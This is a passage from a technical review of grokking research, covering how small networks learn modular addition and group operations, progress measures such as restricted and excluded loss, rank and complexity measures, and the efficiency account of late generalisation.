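The extra factor makes the network more confident about some pairs than others. On the seven-hour clock, with a frequency of 1, these four sums all equal 1:

| Sum | Score of the right answer, clock | Score of the right answer, pizza |
|---|---|---|
| 4 + 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 + 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 3 + 5 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 2 + 6 | 1 | 0.22 |

The numbers 2 and 6 are almost opposite each other on the circle, so their midpoint is close to the centre, where all the lines meet.

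Zhong and colleagues tested the two formulas on a network with constant attention, using one of its three main circles at a time. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits, and the clock formula about 75%. The network got 33% of sums right with a single circle and 91% with all three. Pairs of numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle may not be opposite on another, so each circle partly compensates for pairs that the others handle poorly. A network with ordinary attention got every sum right with three circles, and its confidence depended much less on the difference between the two numbers.

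Yip and colleagues worked out how the hidden units double the angle. Each unit measures how far the midpoint lies in one direction, given by an angle φ, and ReLU removes the negative half of the resulting wave. The clipped wave contains a component at twice the original frequency. Output weights that vary as cos(wc + 2φ) pick out this component when the outputs of many units are added together. In the limit of infinitely many units, the sum becomes an integral:

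∫ ReLU[cos(s + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(2s − wc),

taken over a full turn, with s = w(a + b)/2. The right-hand side is the score that the network needs. A real network has a finite number of units, each of which contributes something like one thin rectangle to the area under a curve. The weights have the pattern that this explanation requires, with each unit's output angle almost exactly twice its input angle. Yip and colleagues confirmed their results on another 150 transformers.

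These methods may not cover most networks. Zhong and colleagues applied a strict test of whether a network's input features form circles. Only 34% of their one-layer transformers passed, and only 6 to 12% of those with two to four layers did. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve, and Zhong and colleagues left detailed analysis of those networks to later work.

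### Are these different mechanisms?

Later work has questioned whether the clock and the pizza are different mechanisms. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined the inputs to the hidden units in one of Zhong and colleagues' clock networks and one of their pizza networks. In both, two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variation within a group of units that shared a frequency. The pattern was the one that midpoints produce, so both networks were adding positions on the circle before the hidden units processed them. In a larger comparison, with 703 networks of each type, the results for ordinary and constant attention were almost indistinguishable. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

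This comparison concerns the first layer of features, whereas Zhong and colleagues relied mainly on the logits, which may be a poor guide to the steps that produced them. Yip and colleagues found that pizza networks also use waves at twice each main frequency. These waves help with pairs that are nearly opposite, and can bring the logits closer to the clock formula than expected. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained on 90% of the table, which usually leaves little delay before generalisation, so their larger comparison may not represent networks that generalised late.

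McCracken and colleagues describe all these networks as using versions of a single, more general method based on the Chinese remainder theorem. Suppose a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. Several numbers fit each remainder, but only 10 fits both. Similarly, hidden units at one frequency favour a group of answers spaced around the clock, and combining several frequencies leaves one answer that fits them all. On a 113-hour clock the groups are only approximate, because 113 is prime and can't be divided into equal groups. On a 66-hour clock, networks tended to use frequencies that divide 66 exactly. When McCracken and colleagues replaced hidden units with idealised waves in networks of up to four layers, accuracy often stayed at 100%.

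The general description covers more networks partly because it leaves out how each one carries out the steps. The accounts disagree about those steps, but in all of them the network combines periodic features at several frequencies. Nanda and colleagues' ablations support that part most directly.

The same features can form in a network with no delay. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained a two-layer network with 512 hidden units on the whole table for a 23-hour clock, so there were no unseen sums to generalise to. Each unit settled on one frequency, and all 11 frequencies were covered. Each unit's signal was noisy, but units with the same frequency had evenly spread angles, so their errors cancelled when the network added them up. Finding this mechanism in a finished network is therefore not evidence that the network generalised late.

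He and colleagues also explain how a unit acquires its frequency. In a simplified version of the network, they prove that frequencies compete within each unit, and that the one with the best combination of initial strength and alignment between the unit's input and output weights comes to dominate. The random starting weights therefore favour some of the final features, although the features form only during training.

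A mechanism can look more complicated than it is if researchers analyse the numbers in the wrong order. With the numbers in their usual order, networks that multiply on a clock appeared to use every frequency, which suggested a different method from addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) analyses a one-layer transformer trained on multiplication with a 113-hour clock. When the numbers are arranged by their discrete logarithms, the exponents that turn multiplication into addition, the input features have only a few frequencies, and the hidden units fall into clear groups, each with its own frequency. The network adds the exponents by the same method that other networks use to add numbers. Failing to find simple waves in the usual order is therefore not evidence that a network has memorised its answers.

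### Two explanations of the same network

Researchers have also disagreed about networks that learned to combine reorderings of five objects (the group S5). In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed that these networks multiply matrices. A matrix can represent each reordering, and multiplying two of these matrices gives the matrix for doing one reordering after the other. The clock method for modular addition is a special case in which the matrices represent rotations around a circle.

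In this account, the network looks up matrices for the reorderings a and b, multiplies them, and multiplies the result by the inverse of the matrix for each possible answer c. The score for c is the sum of the final matrix's diagonal entries, and it is largest when c is right. The network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely appeared to use two sets of matrices. One set consists of 4 × 4 matrices. The other has a single number for each reordering, 1 if the reordering takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number.

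The predicted scores explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits, and removing the rest of the logits didn't affect the loss. When Chughtai and colleagues removed the part of the hidden units' output that corresponds to the product of the 4 × 4 matrices, the loss rose from 0.000002 to 7.55, which is higher than the 4.79 expected from random guessing among the 120 answers.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of network on the same task but reached a different conclusion. They found that its hidden units sort reorderings into sets called cosets. One such set contains every reordering that puts a particular object in a particular position. There are 25 sets of this kind, and knowing which ones a reordering belongs to is enough to identify it. They found no evidence that the network multiplied matrices, apart from the single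 numbers that mark a reordering as even or odd.

A hidden unit adds a number that depends on the first reordering to one that depends on the second. If the combined reordering belongs to the unit's set, the two numbers cancel and the unit outputs zero. A nonzero output therefore rules out every answer in that set. Together, enough units of this kind rule out every answer except the right one.

The two explanations can predict the same logits, so a close fit to the logits supports both equally. For the 4 × 4 matrices, the sum of the diagonal entries is one less than the number of objects that a reordering leaves in place. The score for c is therefore one less than the number of positions in which c agrees with the correct answer. That number of positions equals the number of the 25 sets that contain both c and the correct answer.

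Stander and colleagues looked for experiments where the explanations might predict different results. In their account, ReLU is a handicap because a unit also outputs zero when its two numbers have a negative total. They replaced ReLU with the absolute value, so that a unit would output zero only when the numbers cancelled. The loss fell, which the matrix explanation doesn't predict. When they reversed the sign of the numbers for only one of the two reorderings, which stops the numbers from cancelling, accuracy fell from nearly 100% to zero. When they reversed the sign for both, accuracy stayed at 100%. They repeated these experiments on 128 networks.

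Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found a structure that both earlier papers had missed. The matrices are involved, but each one only rearranges a small set of vectors that the network has learned. This connects the matrices to the discrete sets that Stander and colleagues observed.

Wu and colleagues also introduced a stricter test. They turned each explanation into a program that proves a minimum accuracy for a given network in less time than checking every input. Using their own explanation, they proved at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained on S5, but they couldn't obtain a useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone. For the other 55%, their explanation may be incomplete or the proof may be too conservative.

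The dispute is a reason for caution about ablations. Chughtai and colleagues' ablations correctly identified parts of the network that its answers depend on, but didn't establish what those parts were computing. Similarly, in modular addition, the evidence that the ten directions matter is stronger than the evidence for how the network computes their values.

### Sparse and dense subnetworks

The units a network relies on before and after it generalises are easier to identify on a simpler task. In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) trained a network with 1,000 hidden units on sparse parity. Each input is a list of 40 values, each either 1 or −1, and the answer is the product of the values at three fixed positions. The network had to learn those positions from 1,000 training examples. It fitted the training set early and generalised much later.

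Merrill and colleagues removed as many units as they could without changing any of the network's predictions, starting with those that had the smallest incoming weights. Before test accuracy rose, the predictions depended on a large part of the network. At the end of training, six units were enough to give the same predictions in three of the five runs, and eight in the other two.

These numbers suggest how the network computes its answers. Three values of 1 or −1 have eight possible patterns, and a network can solve the task with one unit for each pattern. Merrill and colleagues also found a way to do it with six units. They speculate that the trained networks use these solutions, but they didn't show that the trained units detect those patterns. A four-unit solution also exists, but none of their networks appeared to learn it.

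Merrill and colleagues also traced the final units back through training. The weights of those units began to grow rapidly shortly before test accuracy rose, while the weights of most other units shrank. They describe this as competition between a dense subnetwork that generalises badly and a sparse one that generalises well. The timing fits that description, but they didn't prevent the sparse units from growing or remove the dense ones early, so the experiment doesn't establish that competition caused the gain in test accuracy.

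The earlier solution may not have been pure memorisation either. Merrill and colleagues trained a transformer on modular addition and found that its test accuracy was above chance before the late rise. The accuracy was about what the network would achieve if it ignored the order of the two numbers, and so could answer 3 + 5 after training on 5 + 3. On division, where order matters, early test accuracy was near zero. They concluded that the early network was "not exactly memorizing". A network's memorising mechanism may therefore get some new examples right, which makes it harder to separate from a generalising one.

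The idea of two separate subnetworks may not apply to transformers. According to *Where Grokking Happens* (2026), the small transformers it examines adapt a mechanism that already extends across the network, rather than switching from one module to another. Attention is already the most important component when the network memorises. Some periodic features in the first layer later become useful for inputs outside the training set, mainly through their effect on the final layer of hidden units. This doesn't contradict the result for sparse parity, which comes from a much simpler network without attention. But the final weights of a transformer can't by themselves show whether a periodic mechanism replaced a separate memorising mechanism or developed out of it.

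## Internal measurements taken during the delay

Researchers can use copies of the weights saved during training to check whether a network changes internally while its training and test accuracy are both flat.

The idea of looking for such hidden progress comes from Barak, Edelman and colleagues' *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022). They trained networks on sparse parity, a task in which only a few positions of the input determine the answer. The error stayed near 50% for most of a run and then fell quickly. None of their million runs succeeded early, as some would be expected to if training were searching at random for the right positions. Runs that started from the same weights also took similar amounts of time, even when trained on different examples.

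Barak and colleagues' analysis points to steady growth instead. From the first step, the gradient differs slightly between the relevant positions and the others, and training amplifies the difference. They proved that in an idealised network with at least three relevant positions in a long list, the error is 49% or more for almost all of the training time. The growth can still be seen during this time by measuring the largest change in any weight since the start of training. They called such a quantity a progress measure because it depends on the current weights and predicts how long success will take.

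Most of these runs used fresh examples at every step, so the networks had no fixed training set to memorise. When trained on a small fixed set, the networks fitted it first and generalised later. Showing that the computation behind memorised answers changes requires a measure that separates the memorising mechanism from the generalising one, which progress on fresh examples doesn't do.

### Restricted and excluded loss

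Nanda and colleagues built two such measures from the mechanism they had found, which adds numbers as angles at five key frequencies. At each saved checkpoint, they took the network's logits for every pair of inputs and used a Fourier transform to rewrite them as sums of waves in the two numbers. Of the 12,769 possible waves, 20 belong to the five key frequencies.

Restricted loss is the loss after keeping only those 20 waves and a constant. It is low only if the key frequencies can produce the right answers by themselves, so it tracks the generalising mechanism.

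Excluded loss is the loss on the training set after removing only the 20 waves. Memorised answers make an irregular pattern that takes waves of every frequency to describe, so removing 20 of them should raise the loss only slightly. Excluded loss therefore stays low as long as the memorising mechanism can produce the training answers on its own.

An artificial example with two possible answers shows how the measures behave. Suppose that on a training example the memorising mechanism adds m to the margin and the generalising mechanism adds g, and that on an unseen example the memorising mechanism favours the wrong answer by the same amount, so the margin is g − m.

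| m | g | Training loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Margin on the unseen example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.00005 | 0.69 | 0.00005 | −10 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.00005 | 0.13 | 0.0003 | −6 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.00005 | 0.02 | 0.002 | −2 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.00005 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 2 |
| 0 | 10 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 | 0.69 | 10 |

The training loss stays the same throughout, although the memorising mechanism produces the training answer in the first row and the generalising mechanism produces it in the last. By the second row, the generalising mechanism could answer the unseen example on its own, but the memorising mechanism outweighs it until the fourth.

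### The three phases

Nanda and colleagues divided their main network's training into three phases. Each step used the whole training set, so one epoch was one step.

Memorisation lasted until about epoch 1,400. During this phase, training loss and excluded loss fell together while restricted loss stayed high, so the network was answering its training sums without using the key frequencies.

The generalising mechanism formed between epochs 1,400 and 9,400. During this period, training loss and test loss were flat, but excluded loss rose, restricted loss began to fall, and the sum of the squared weights fell smoothly.

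During the phase that Nanda and colleagues call cleanup, between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, training removed what was left of the memorising mechanism. Test loss dropped suddenly, restricted loss kept falling and excluded loss levelled off. The squared weights fell sharply, and the remaining weights became concentrated on a few frequencies.

The rise in excluded loss is strong evidence that the computation behind unchanged training answers can change. At epoch 1,400 the network could answer its training sums without the key frequencies, but by epoch 9,400 it needed them, although its training loss had hardly changed. The growth of a second mechanism alongside the first would not raise excluded loss. In the example above, raising g while m stays at 10 leaves it unchanged. Scaling up all the logits would not explain the rise either, because that would lower excluded loss on any sum the remaining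 waves got right. The part of the logits outside the key frequencies must have become worse at the training sums, so the memorising mechanism was probably weakening long before cleanup began.

The generalising mechanism formed well before test accuracy jumped, though not completely, since restricted loss was still falling during cleanup.

Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, took the same two measurements in 29 transformers that learned addition on a 97-hour clock. They define the onset of grokking as the first checkpoint with 95% test accuracy. Restricted loss had fallen halfway about 2,000 steps before the onset, and excluded loss had risen halfway about 1,000 steps before it. This order agrees with Nanda and colleagues' account, but average test accuracy had already reached 16% at 3,000 steps before the onset, so both midpoints came while accuracy was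 already rising. The measurements covered only the last 3,000 steps before the onset and would have missed any earlier change.

The excluded loss in these networks also rose to about 16 by the onset, whereas guessing among 97 answers gives a loss of 4.6. If the memorising mechanism had only faded, the loss would have been no higher than that. The waves outside the key frequencies must therefore have pushed the output towards wrong answers, so excluded loss doesn't measure only how much memorisation remains.

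On another task, restricted loss gave almost no advance sign of the fall in test loss. In *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, Lin and Wang (2026) trained networks to judge whether two whole numbers have the same parity. The right answers form a checkerboard, so they could define restricted loss from the task itself. In the four runs they examined, restricted loss stayed near chance for almost the whole delay of several thousand epochs and began to fall only about 50 epochs before test loss did. However, the effect of a brief change in weight decay became predictable about 4,000 epochs before test accuracy reached 90%, so something in the networks was changing earlier.

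### Measures that don't require knowing the algorithm

Researchers rarely know a network's algorithm well enough to define restricted loss, so many have measured more general quantities. The simplest is the weight norm.

Another internal measurement is complexity. A rule takes less space to describe than a table of memorised answers, so the weights of a network that has learned a rule should compress into a smaller file. Raw weights compress badly because they contain noise from their random initialisation, so DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, first simplified the weights as far as they could without changing the training loss by more than a fixed amount, then compressed the result. The compressed file's size is an upper limit on the network's complexity.

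Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, measured relative flatness, which combines how sharply the loss curves when the last layer's weights change with the size of those weights. Rescaling a hidden unit doesn't affect it. They also measured how tightly the training examples cluster by answer in the last hidden layer, by adding up

(V + V′) / (2‖μ − μ′‖²)

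over all pairs of answers, where μ and μ′ are the average features for the two answers and V and V′ are the spreads around them. A low value means tight, well-separated clusters.

In *ILDR*, Golwala (2026) measured class separation on held-out examples by dividing the average squared distance between clusters by the average spread within them. Memorising the training set can't directly inflate this ratio. Golwala counted the ratio as having risen once it reached 2.5 times its value at step 3,000, and the weight norm as having fallen once it dropped below 75% of its value at that step.

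| Measure | Task | When it moved relative to the rise in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Weight norm | Multiplication, eight runs (Golwala) | After, by 450 steps on average |
| Weight norm | Reorderings of five objects, one run (Golwala) | Before, by 12,600 steps |
| Weight norm | Matching even and odd numbers, 30 runs (Lin and Wang) | Stayed within about 4% of its starting value throughout the delay |
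| Complexity | Modular arithmetic (DeMoss and colleagues) | Rose during memorisation and fell with the rise |
| Relative flatness | Modular arithmetic, three runs (Han and colleagues) | Improved sharply with the rise |
| Clustering of training examples | Modular arithmetic, three runs (Han and colleagues) | Began before, during memorisation |
| Separation of held-out examples | Multiplication, eight runs (Golwala) | Before, by 950 steps on average |

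The weight norm did not fall at a consistent time relative to grokking. Golwala describes the fall as a consequence of grokking, which fits the multiplication runs but not the run on reorderings. In that run, the norm crossed its threshold at step 7,600, before test accuracy reached 95% at step 20,200. The result from the multiplication runs also depends on the threshold, because a smaller fall in the norm could have come earlier.

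The results for complexity are more consistent. DeMoss and colleagues found that networks without regularisation stayed complex and never generalised. *Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence* (2026) also reports that several rough measures of complexity fell together when networks generalised on modular arithmetic. It presents simplification as a hypothesis about transformers, not a proven result about gradient descent.

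The direction of change can vary as well as the timing. *A Topological Signature of Learning under Noisy Labels* (2026) measures how prominent the loops are in the cloud of points formed by a network's features on 300 test examples. Loop prominence fell across the jump in ten of twelve runs and rose slightly in the other two. Truong cites work by Tang and colleagues that applied a similar measure to the numbers representing the input symbols and found that it rose sharply at generalisation.

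### Does a fall in rank cause generalisation?

Many researchers have noticed that the rank of a network's weight matrices falls around the time it generalises. Mehendale and Chopra tested whether this fall causes the gain. A matrix acts more strongly in some directions than in others, and its singular values record how strongly. If pᵢ is each singular value's share of their total, the effective rank is

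exp(−sum of pᵢ log pᵢ).

Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4, while the values 10, 1, 1 and 1 give about 2.2.

Mehendale and Chopra trained 30 one-layer transformers on 30% of the table for addition modulo 97, with a weight decay of 1, for up to 25,000 steps. The 29 that generalised had all memorised the training set within 250 steps, but they began to generalise at different times, between steps 6,500 and 21,000. A fall in rank triggered by memorisation would therefore come at about the same step in every run, whereas one that was part of the later transition to generalisation would shift with the start of that transition.

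Weight decay lowers the effective rank whether or not the network goes on to generalise, because by step 4,000 it has shrunk what remains of the random starting weights to 2% of their original size. Mehendale and Chopra therefore looked for a second fall after step 4,000, in the matrix that feeds the hidden units. This fall was steepest about 900 steps after the onset on average, whether the onset came early or late. From step 4,000 to the end of training, the effective rank fell by about 60% in networks that generalised, but by only 15 to 23% in seven that memorised without generalising.

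The second fall in rank began about 1,900 steps before the onset, but by then test accuracy had already passed 10% in 28 of the 29 networks. The fall is therefore part of the transition and was not an early sign of it in these networks.

To test for cause, Mehendale and Chopra limited the rank from the start of training. They wrote a weight matrix as a product AB, where A has only r columns, so the matrix's rank can't exceed r. Writing the matrix as a product changes how gradient descent behaves even when r is too large to limit the rank, so the fair comparison is with a product whose rank is unrestricted. They ran each setting five times, and the average onsets below include only the runs that generalised.

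| Largest rank allowed | Hidden-layer matrix: runs that generalised | Average onset | Matrix representing the input symbols: runs that generalised | Average onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 5 | 14,100 | 5 | 18,050 |
| 32 | 5 | 14,350 | 1 | 15,750 |
| 24 | 4 | 16,312 | 4 | 16,312 |
| 16 | 3 | 16,417 | 0 | none |
| 8 | 1 | 12,500 | 0 | none |

The finished networks needed only about 13 directions of the hidden-layer matrix and 8 of the matrix that represents the symbols, so most of these limits left enough room for the final solution. Even so, with the hidden-layer matrix limited to 32 directions, generalisation began at roughly the same time as before, and tighter limits delayed or prevented it. Limits on the symbol matrix prevented generalisation in 15 of 20 runs.

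The results for the symbol matrix are irregular, since networks did better with a limit of 24 than with 32. The unrestricted runs also needed an average of 18,050 of the 25,000 available steps, so some of the networks that failed might have generalised later.

Mehendale and Chopra conclude that falling rank is a signature of grokking, not its cause. Their experiment is good evidence that low rank from the start doesn't make the network generalise sooner. But such a limit also constrains the network while it memorises and while it builds new features, so it doesn't reproduce a late fall in rank, which might still help to complete the rise in test accuracy.

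In a simpler network without attention, writing the first layer's matrix as a product, with no limit on its rank, moved the onset of generalisation from about step 12,500 to about step 1,700. Limiting the rank to 32 then delayed the onset to about step 4,100. If the rank-limited network were compared only with the ordinary one, the limit would seem to make generalisation three times as fast.

The simpler network also shows how growing margins can be mistaken for a simpler computation. Mehendale and Chopra counted how many of the 128 directions in its first layer they had to keep to preserve 99% of its test accuracy. Between steps 12,500 and 20,000, that number fell from 110 to 65. But the median margin grew from 0.11 to 0.47 over the same period, so the outputs could change more before any answer did. Keeping the outputs within 10% of their original values took about 122 directions both before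 the onset and at step 20,000. The transformers did simplify by this stricter test. Over the 3,000 steps before the onset, the number of directions needed for each matrix fell from between 27 and 53 to between 11 and 17.

### Choosing when to measure

Effective rank keeps falling long after the jump, so a value measured at the jump overstates the rank of the finished mechanism. In Truong's July 2026 audit, the effective rank of the symbol representations at the jump was typically three to five times its final value in networks without attention, and 1.3 to 1.5 times its final value in transformers.

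In the networks without attention, the rank took a median of about 17,000 further steps to settle for multiplication and 18,000 for addition, roughly as long as the networks had taken to generalise. The rank counts as settled once it has completed 90% of its fall after the jump. The ratio of the two times ranges from 0.65 to 1.46 under stricter or looser definitions.

This doesn't contradict Mehendale and Chopra's figure of 900 steps, because they used a different matrix and timed the steepest part of the fall, whereas Truong waited until the fall was nearly over.

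The design of the network also affects the lag. Truong changed only one thing in a transformer, adding layer normalisation, which keeps the values passing between layers at a standard scale. The share of the total fall in rank that was complete by the jump then went from 87% to 25%. There were few runs. Truong also measured the fall from the random starting weights, so some of the 87% may be the early decay that Mehendale and Chopra excluded, which happens whether or not a network generalises.

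Training for longer doesn't fully solve the problem. In some networks with weak weight decay, the effective rank held steady at about 22 after the jump, then fell to about 4 much later as the weight norm doubled. Truong's procedure therefore checks that the effective rank has levelled off before using its final value as a reference. Truong also withdrew an earlier finding that the limit on the weight norm determined when the rank settled. For addition, the correlation dropped from 0.95 to 0.29 when the experiment was extended to more limits.

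### Early warnings and false alarms

Researchers could in principle use a measure that changes early to predict that a network is about to generalise. To test such a measure, they need both networks that generalise and networks that never do. Mehendale and Chopra measured how closely the weights followed waves of a single frequency. This measure rose before generalisation began in nearly every network that generalised, but it also rose in all seven transformers that didn't, and in all five simpler networks trained on random labels.

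The networks trained on random labels are the better test, because they had no rule to learn. Six of the seven transformers had weaker weight decay, which usually lengthens the delay. They might have generalised after the 25,000-step budget ran out, in which case the warning was early rather than false.

Mehendale and Chopra tried 63 combinations of measures and settings on the simpler network. Only one, based on the size of the gradient, gave an early warning in every run that generalised and gave no false alarms. They treat this result as exploratory, since one success among 63 attempts could be luck. Golwala tried a different signal, based on a running average of the gradient. It appeared 2,300 steps before generalisation in one run and 6,500 steps after it in another.

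*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) uses stricter definitions to avoid such problems. A warning counts only if the signal exceeds both ten times its early value and a fixed minimum, and a network counts as having generalised only once it reaches at least 98% accuracy in three consecutive evaluations. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) predicts when the jump will occur in individual runs, with a stated range of error. Its own indicator based on singular values looked promising at first but failed a confirmation test.

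### Timing, cause and hindsight

If a change begins only after test accuracy has risen, it can't have caused the rise. A change that comes first might be the cause, but it might also be a side effect of something else or a sign that training has gone on longer.

Han and colleagues' experiments show that the property that changes first is not necessarily the cause of generalisation. Clustering began before generalisation, while flatness improved only with it. But networks that classify photographs generalised just as well when the researchers discouraged clustering. Pushing networks away from flat solutions delayed generalisation, even on tasks where it normally has no delay. The researchers call flatness "potentially necessary". Their caution is reasonable because a penalty strong enough to prevent flat solutions may disrupt learning in other ways.

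Nanda and colleagues' account has a similar gap. Restricted and excluded loss show that the memorising and generalising mechanisms were both changing, but not which change caused the jump in test accuracy. The jump came while the memorising mechanism was disappearing, which suggests that its removal let the generalising mechanism determine the answers. But growth in the generalising mechanism could also explain it. In the example with m and g, the unseen answer becomes correct when g exceeds m, which can happen through growth in g without any fall in m.

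Researchers have also relaxed their requirements for a progress measure. Barak and colleagues wanted it to predict when training would succeed, and Nanda and colleagues described measures that precede a sudden change and are causally linked to it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on network internals, requires only that the quantity vary continuously as a mechanism forms, so that it can track the mechanism before behaviour changes.

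A further objection to restricted and excluded loss is that Nanda and colleagues chose the five frequencies by looking at the finished network. Any network eventually gets closer to its final state during training, so a measure of similarity to that state will rise whatever the network is doing. Gradual movement towards the final frequencies is therefore weak evidence of a mechanism.

The objection is weaker against excluded loss. The researchers chose the five frequencies with hindsight, but removing them from the network as it was at epoch 9,400 still damages its answers on the training data. A useful control would be to remove other sets of five frequencies at the same checkpoints, to test whether these five mattered more than most. Lin and Wang avoided the problem by taking their pattern from the task, and on that task they found almost no early progress.

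These measures can't be used as a forecast because they depend on knowing which frequencies the network ends up using. Halfway through the delay, nobody could have known which five of the 56 frequencies those would be, out of about 3.8 million possible sets. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general way to predict when the jump will come.

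## Experiments that bring on, prevent or reverse late generalisation

To distinguish the causes of late generalisation from changes that only accompany it, researchers have altered training by removing data, blocking part of the gradient or holding the weights to a fixed size.

### How much data the network has to memorise

Networks usually generalise late only when the training set is small, and below some size they don't generalise at all. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) attributes both facts to the efficiency of the network's mechanisms, meaning the size of the logits a mechanism produces for a given weight norm. Once the network gets the training answers right, cross-entropy still favours larger logits, while weight decay favours smaller weights. If two mechanisms both give the right training answers, the network can keep the same logits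 with smaller weights by relying more on the more efficient one.

In this account, late generalisation needs a generalising mechanism that is more efficient than the memorising one but slower to learn. To show that these conditions are enough, Varma and colleagues simulated a model made of two lookup tables. Both tables give the right answer to every training example. On test examples, the generalising table is still right, but the memorising table gives a wrong answer with high confidence. The model multiplies the generalising table's output by a weight G and the memorising table's by a weight M, then adds the results. The correct logit is therefore G + M on a training example, and the margin on a test example is G − M.

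The weight norm needed to give a table the weight w was P·w^(1/1.2), with P = 1 for the generalising table and P = 2 for the memorising one. If the squared norms of the two tables add up, four ways of producing the same training logit compare as follows:

| G | M | Correct logit on a training example | Squared weight norm | Margin on a test example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 186 | −10 |
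| 5 | 5 | 10 | 73 | 0 |
| 8.9 | 1.1 | 10 | 43 | 7.8 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 46 | 10 |

The training loss is the same in every row, but weight decay favours the third, which keeps a little of the memorising table.

Varma and colleagues made the generalising table slower to learn by writing each table's weight as a product of two numbers and starting one of the generalising table's numbers very low. The memorising table dominated at first. The generalising table began to grow noticeably only around step 2,500, then replaced the memorising one as the total weight norm fell. The test loss never fell when the generalising table was the less efficient of the two, and it followed the training loss from the start when both tables could grow equally fast.

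The tables never change in this simulation, so the late gain comes entirely from a shift in balance. In a real network the generalising mechanism also has to form, and Varma and colleagues leave open why it forms more slowly.

A memorising mechanism needs larger weights to store each new example, whereas a generalising mechanism already gets the new example right. Memorising therefore becomes less efficient as the training set grows. At some critical size the two mechanisms are equally efficient, and below it weight decay favours memorising. The critical size shouldn't depend on the strength of the weight decay, because it depends only on how the two efficiencies compare.

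Varma and colleagues compared memorising with generalising in one-layer transformers that learned addition on a 113-hour clock. To measure memorising alone, they trained networks on random labels. To measure generalising alone, they used large training sets and kept the networks in which the rotation method accounted for over 95% of the size of the logits. For logits of a given size, the memorising networks needed a larger weight norm when they had more examples to store, but the generalising networks did not. However, the norms varied widely with the random starting weights, and some memorising networks needed a smaller norm than generalising ones. Training on random labels also differs from the early phase of ordinary training, when a network may already exploit simple regularities such as 3 + 5 = 5 + 3.

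Near the critical size, the theory allows, but doesn't require, a network to settle on a mixture of the two mechanisms and generalise only partly. Varma and colleagues trained ten networks at each of 20 training-set sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 sums, or about 12 to 16% of the table. At least six of the 200 runs clearly ended up generalising only partly, after a delay, and one example reached a test accuracy of 83%. Many others stayed at a middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalising fully. In one run with 1,532 sums, test accuracy rose to about 55% after 8 million epochs and stayed there for another 10 million. The weight norm then dropped suddenly and test accuracy rose to 100%. Varma and colleagues suspect that the network had found a more efficient generalising mechanism, but they did not identify it.

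Changing the data can also raise test accuracy without teaching a network the rule. Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, trained very small transformers to compute a·b + c·d modulo 10 from 160 of the 10,000 inputs. None of the ten networks generalised. Ootani then trained one network to multiply and another to add, with 80 examples each, and chained them. With a weight decay of 0.1, all ten chains exceeded 70% accuracy on new inputs.

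Each network in the chain was trained on 80 of the 100 possible pairs, so a chain could answer most new questions from memory. In one chain, the adding network correctly answered 97% of the sums in its training set but only 10% of the others.

### Taking the gain away again

The efficiency account predicts that a network will return to memorising if its training set shrinks below the critical size. Varma and colleagues trained networks on the whole addition table, then continued training on subsets of 390 to 1,494 of those sums. With the smallest subsets, test accuracy fell to nearly zero while training accuracy stayed at 100%. With mid-sized subsets, test accuracy settled at an intermediate level.

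Test accuracy dropped at almost the same subset size whatever the strength of the weight decay, as the theory predicted. In experiments on nine other tasks, test accuracy also fell in many cases, and on most tasks the threshold again didn't depend on the decay strength. This is some of the best evidence for the efficiency account, because Varma and colleagues derived the result from the theory before looking for it.

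The critical size depended on where training started. One network trained from scratch reached about 70% test accuracy with around 2,000 sums, whereas networks that had already generalised kept that accuracy with 800 to 1,000. If the two efficiencies alone determined the critical size, the starting point would make no difference. Varma and colleagues conclude that the critical size is an oversimplification, because the starting weights and the course of training also affect which mechanisms a network finds.

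The efficiency account doesn't explain the loss of test accuracy described in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, because the training set had not shrunk and no weight decay favoured one mechanism over another. In the run with 1,532 sums, which did have weight decay, the test loss rose again after about 32 million epochs, and Varma and colleagues say they don't know why. Lyu and colleagues' reversed experiment shows that test accuracy can fall when weight decay slowly leads to a solution that suits the training set but not the task, but this can't be the cause in networks without weight decay.

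### Blocking the growth of the logits

After Prieto and colleagues' networks had fitted their training sets, the weight updates mostly scaled up the logits. In a network with L layers, ReLU units and no constant terms, multiplying every weight by c multiplies the logits by c^L, so moving the weights further in the direction they already point only scales up the logits. In the output layers, the cosine similarity between the updates and this direction reached 0.9, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones.

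This growth eventually causes the rounding errors that make the gradient for the correct answers exactly zero. To test whether those errors stop networks from generalising, Prieto and colleagues trained networks on addition with a 113-hour clock and no weight decay. With enough training data, test accuracy began to rise, then stopped rising when the rounding errors set in. With the smallest training sets, the errors set in before test accuracy had improved at all. Calculating the softmax with 64-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones delayed the point at which improvement stopped, and using 16-bit numbers made it happen sooner. Deliberately setting the gradient for the correct answers to zero stopped generalisation in much the same way.

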